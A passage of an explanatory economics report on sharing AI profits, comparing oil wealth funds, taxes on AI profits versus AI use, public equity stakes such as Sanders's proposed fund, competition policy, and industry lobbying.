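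Here α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, *F* is the fixed cost each firm pays at home, and φ is the access fee. A higher σ means that buyers switch between products more readily. The first term is the gain from cheaper production. The second is the loss to buyers when the access fee drives out some firms and their products. The third is the change in national income, which excludes the fees paid abroad.

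Suppose α is one half, σ is 3, AI cuts unit costs (including the usage fee) by 15.5 per cent, and the access fee is 40 per cent of *F*. The first term is 1.088 and the second is 0.919, so they cancel out. If national income falls by 5 per cent, welfare also falls by 5 per cent. With no access fee and no fall in income, welfare would rise by nearly 9 per cent.

The first two terms cancel because the monopolist in this example charges as much as it can. It raises its fees until a firm would do just as well without AI. If wages have not changed, buyers then gain no more from lower prices than they lose because some products are no longer sold. A regulator that capped only one of the two fees might achieve little, because the monopolist could raise the other.

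Displaced workers can lose from both lower pay and the monopolist's high prices. In a standard model, expensive AI at least protects their jobs. But in this model, firms automate either fully or not at all, so a slightly higher fee for AI raises prices without bringing back any jobs.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including a single supplier. Competition between developers makes that unrealistic for AI models, though less so for advanced chips. The analysis also leaves out people who use chatbots at home, and exports that AI might make cheaper. On exports, Athey and Scott Morton reply that prices would fall if every country adopted AI at once. They show that an importing country can lose, but do not estimate how likely this is. They add that their analysis may also apply to a country whose own AI companies make the profits but do not spread them widely.

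### Oil money in Norway, Alaska, Nigeria and Chad

Oil has also brought very large profits to a few companies, and some governments have turned most of that money into public income. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent. It also lets companies deduct their investment immediately and refunds the tax value of losses, so the state bears 78 per cent of the costs too. Suppose a field costs 100 to develop and later brings in 150. The state contributes 78 and receives 117. The company contributes 22 and receives 33, a return of 50 per cent. It would have earned the same return without the tax, so any field worth developing without the tax remains worth developing.

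Since 1996 Norway has put its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. As a rule, the government spends no more than the fund's expected return, now about 3 per cent a year. By the end of 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. It owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, although Norwegians are less than 0.1 per cent of the world's people. Norway imports most of its AI, but its share of the suppliers' profits may well exceed the rent it pays them.

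Alaska's constitution reserves at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties for a similar fund, which has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But the constitution protects only the fund's capital, not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and legislators have since had to decide each year how to divide the budget between the dividend, schools and other services.

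Nigeria earned roughly $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, yet its income per person was no higher in 2000 than in 1970. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian, who compiled these figures, blame waste and corruption. Chad tried to avoid these problems with a law it passed in 1999 in return for the World Bank's support for a pipeline. The law reserved most of the country's oil revenue for purposes such as health and education, and a tenth for future generations. In 2006, less than three years after the oil began to flow, the government abolished the savings fund and allowed itself to spend more on security.

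Norway had competitive elections, independent courts and a capable civil service long before it had oil. In a 2006 comparison of many countries, Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found that natural resources slowed economic growth where institutions were weak but not where they were strong. A fund's written rules therefore matter less than whether voters and courts can make a government follow them.

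AI profits are harder to tax than oil profits, even for a government with strong institutions, because a software company can assign its patents to a subsidiary in Bermuda and report the profit there, while an oil company cannot move an oil field. Drucker and Freedman (2026), in *Trump Clears Way for Corporate Tax Dodge Hidden in the Fine Print*, reviewed the filings of nearly 500 companies for the New York Times. They found that companies had avoided at least $40 billion in income tax since the start of 2025 by attributing profits to low-tax places, often ones where they had no employees, offices or customers.

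Oil is also in the ground whether or not anybody profits from it, while AI exists only because investors paid to develop it. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) argues that Norway's and Alaska's funds cannot serve as models because Silicon Valley's companies are too different from the industries behind those funds. The comparison works better for the AI industry's power stations and grid-connected land. These cannot move to a tax haven, so a government can tax their rents much as it taxes oil.

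### Taxing profits or taxing use

Some companies that expect to profit from AI have proposed taxing those profits. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) quotes an OpenAI paper from April that suggests higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns", as well as taxes on automated labour. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents these as ideas to start a discussion.

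In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. The paper ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it recommends wage insurance, retraining and letting publicly supported savings accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance, and it reserves new taxes and basic income for unprecedented unemployment. A government that waited until then to introduce the taxes would collect little from profits made while most people still had jobs.

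The effect of a tax depends greatly on whether it falls on profits or on use. In the earlier example of a market with 100 possible buyers, a monopolist with a unit cost of 20 charges 60 and sells 40 units. The table compares two taxes that each raise 600.

| | No tax | Tax of 20 per unit | Tax of 37.5% on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Buyers keep | 800 | 450 | 800 |
| Monopolist keeps | 1,600 | 900 | 1,000 |
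| Government receives | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 2,400 | 1,950 | 2,400 |

The tax on use raises the price of the service and drives away a quarter of its buyers. The tax on rent changes neither the price nor the number of buyers, because the monopolist's most profitable price is the same with or without the tax. A tax on each task that AI performs may protect some jobs, but it would slow the spread of the technology.

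The usual objection to taxing profits is that companies will invest and innovate less. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* estimates that the 2025 write-offs reduced the cost of using capital by 2.3 per cent and would raise investment by only 1.4 per cent. York's colleagues expect the permanent write-offs to add 0.7 per cent to GDP in the long run. If small tax increases have effects of a similar size in the other direction, they would do limited harm. These figures don't show what a large tax on AI alone would do, since developers could move or investors could choose another industry. The objection is also stronger when the state only taxes successes than when it shares the cost of failures too, as Norway does.

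### Public shares in AI companies

A public stake avoids some of the problems of a profits tax, because a shareholder in the parent company has a claim on its profits wherever the company reports them. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest proposal of this kind in June 2026. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time tax that would transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. An annual dividend of 5 per cent of the fund would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

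Paying that much might be difficult. A company such as OpenAI, which still loses money, has no profits to distribute, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay the dividend. The fund would then shrink unless share prices rose fast enough to offset the sales.

OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance, according to The Next Web (2026). Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, Tom's Hardware reports. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes in companies more generally and argues that critics overlook the civic benefits.

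Analysts quoted by The Center Square warn that Sanders's bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. A one-time tax cannot discourage investment already made, but investors who have lost half their shares once may expect another such tax. This objection applies less to a fund that buys its shares or receives them from willing companies.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with a stake in AI companies would have an incentive never to let them fail. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want the government to own stakes in them as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

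A fund that owned half of every AI company would also gain if those companies stopped competing. In the same example, if three competing firms merged into a monopoly, their combined profit would rise from 1,200 to 1,600. The public would gain 200 through the fund, half of the increase, but lose 1,000 as buyers. A government that judged its success by the fund's value would be tempted to allow the merger. Norway's fund avoids much of this conflict by investing only abroad and owning a small part of each company.

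### Competition policy and public investment

Athey and Scott Morton would rather prevent the rent from arising. They argue that most people will gain only if the price of AI falls as its cost does, and that governments can bring this about through competition policy or by regulating both kinds of fee. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that removing monopoly profits too aggressively could slow the progress of advanced AI if those profits are the main reward for developing it. This objection is weak when the rent goes to the owner of an old power station that profits from a shortage, and stronger when it goes to a developer that must pay for its next model.

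A fourth group of proposals concerns what people need besides AI itself to benefit from it. MIT Sloan's *5 investments to close the gap between AI wealth and welfare* reports a study of earlier general-purpose technologies that recommends public investment in areas such as skills and institutions, alongside private investment in AI. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that governments pay for more teaching, nursing and care, which would give displaced workers useful jobs.

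But governments can choose the wrong complement, as the $27 billion spent on digital medical records suggests. The benefit may also go to whoever owns the next bottleneck, such as landlords in a city that allows no new homes. Public investment therefore works best where people lack only one thing and the government can supply it cheaply, as on American farms in the 1930s.

### Whether the winners can block the sharing

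All of these proposals need a government willing to adopt them. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people who profit from a technology also gain the political influence to decide how it is used and who shares in the proceeds. By their account, lords and the Church in medieval England took most of the gain from better mills and farming methods because they controlled the land and the mills. British workers shared in the gains of industry only after winning the right to form unions and, later, to vote.

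The British case is weaker than the book suggests, because Crafts's figures show no fall in labour's share of income between 1800 and 1860. The general argument is also hard to test, since one can count any period when workers prospered as one when they had enough power.

Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to steer innovation towards technologies that help workers instead of replacing them, but it is hard to predict which technologies will do so. Cash machines took over a large part of a bank teller's job, yet the number of American tellers rose for decades afterwards. The economist James Bessen explains that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

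There is better evidence for the narrower claim that companies use their profits to protect their profits. In May 2010, Australia's government announced a 40 per cent tax on mining profits above a normal return. As with Norway's tax, the state would also have shared in losses. Mining companies spent about A$22 million on a campaign against it, and within two months of the announcement the governing party had replaced its prime minister. His successor negotiated a much weaker tax with the largest companies, which raised very little money before a later government repealed it in 2014.

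American technology companies have also won favourable rules. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the largest of them, reports that their trade groups lobbied for the immediate deduction of research costs. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Tesla stood to gain $75 billion from it. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) attribute the low taxes of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla partly to their leaders' public support for Trump. But many economists favour such deductions, and companies in every industry received them, so Congress might have passed them anyway.

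Progreso Weekly's *Zero taxes, $852M in influence* describes 88 corporations that paid no federal income tax in 2025 and had spent about $852 million on campaigns and lobbying over recent election cycles. They avoided $22.1 billion in tax that year, 26 times as much as they had spent. If this spending influenced tax policy, it was cheap compared with the tax at stake. But the ratio doesn't measure the return on lobbying, because most of these corporations would have owed less than the full rate without it.

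Powerful companies have also lost political fights. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, but a constitutional amendment ratified in 1913 allowed one, and the top rate reached 77 per cent in 1918. The electricity holding companies failed to stop the 1935 Act that broke them up. In both cases the public was angry about concentrated wealth, and reformers had won large majorities in Congress.

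AI is now unpopular enough to make something similar possible. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 per cent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Amodei has used the prospect of public anger to argue for taxes. Fortune reported in January 2026 that he had warned billionaires to support a well-designed tax or face "a bad version designed by a mob".

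The congressional elections of November 2026 tested the AI industry's influence. Investors and executives had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposed strict regulation of AI. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well. Money alone evidently did not decide these races. Anthropic had given $20 million to one of the safety groups, however, so the races did not simply set companies against the public. Transformer also found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though any law would still need President Trump's signature. The campaign groups had fought mainly over how to regulate AI, and much less over who should own it or how to tax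 it.
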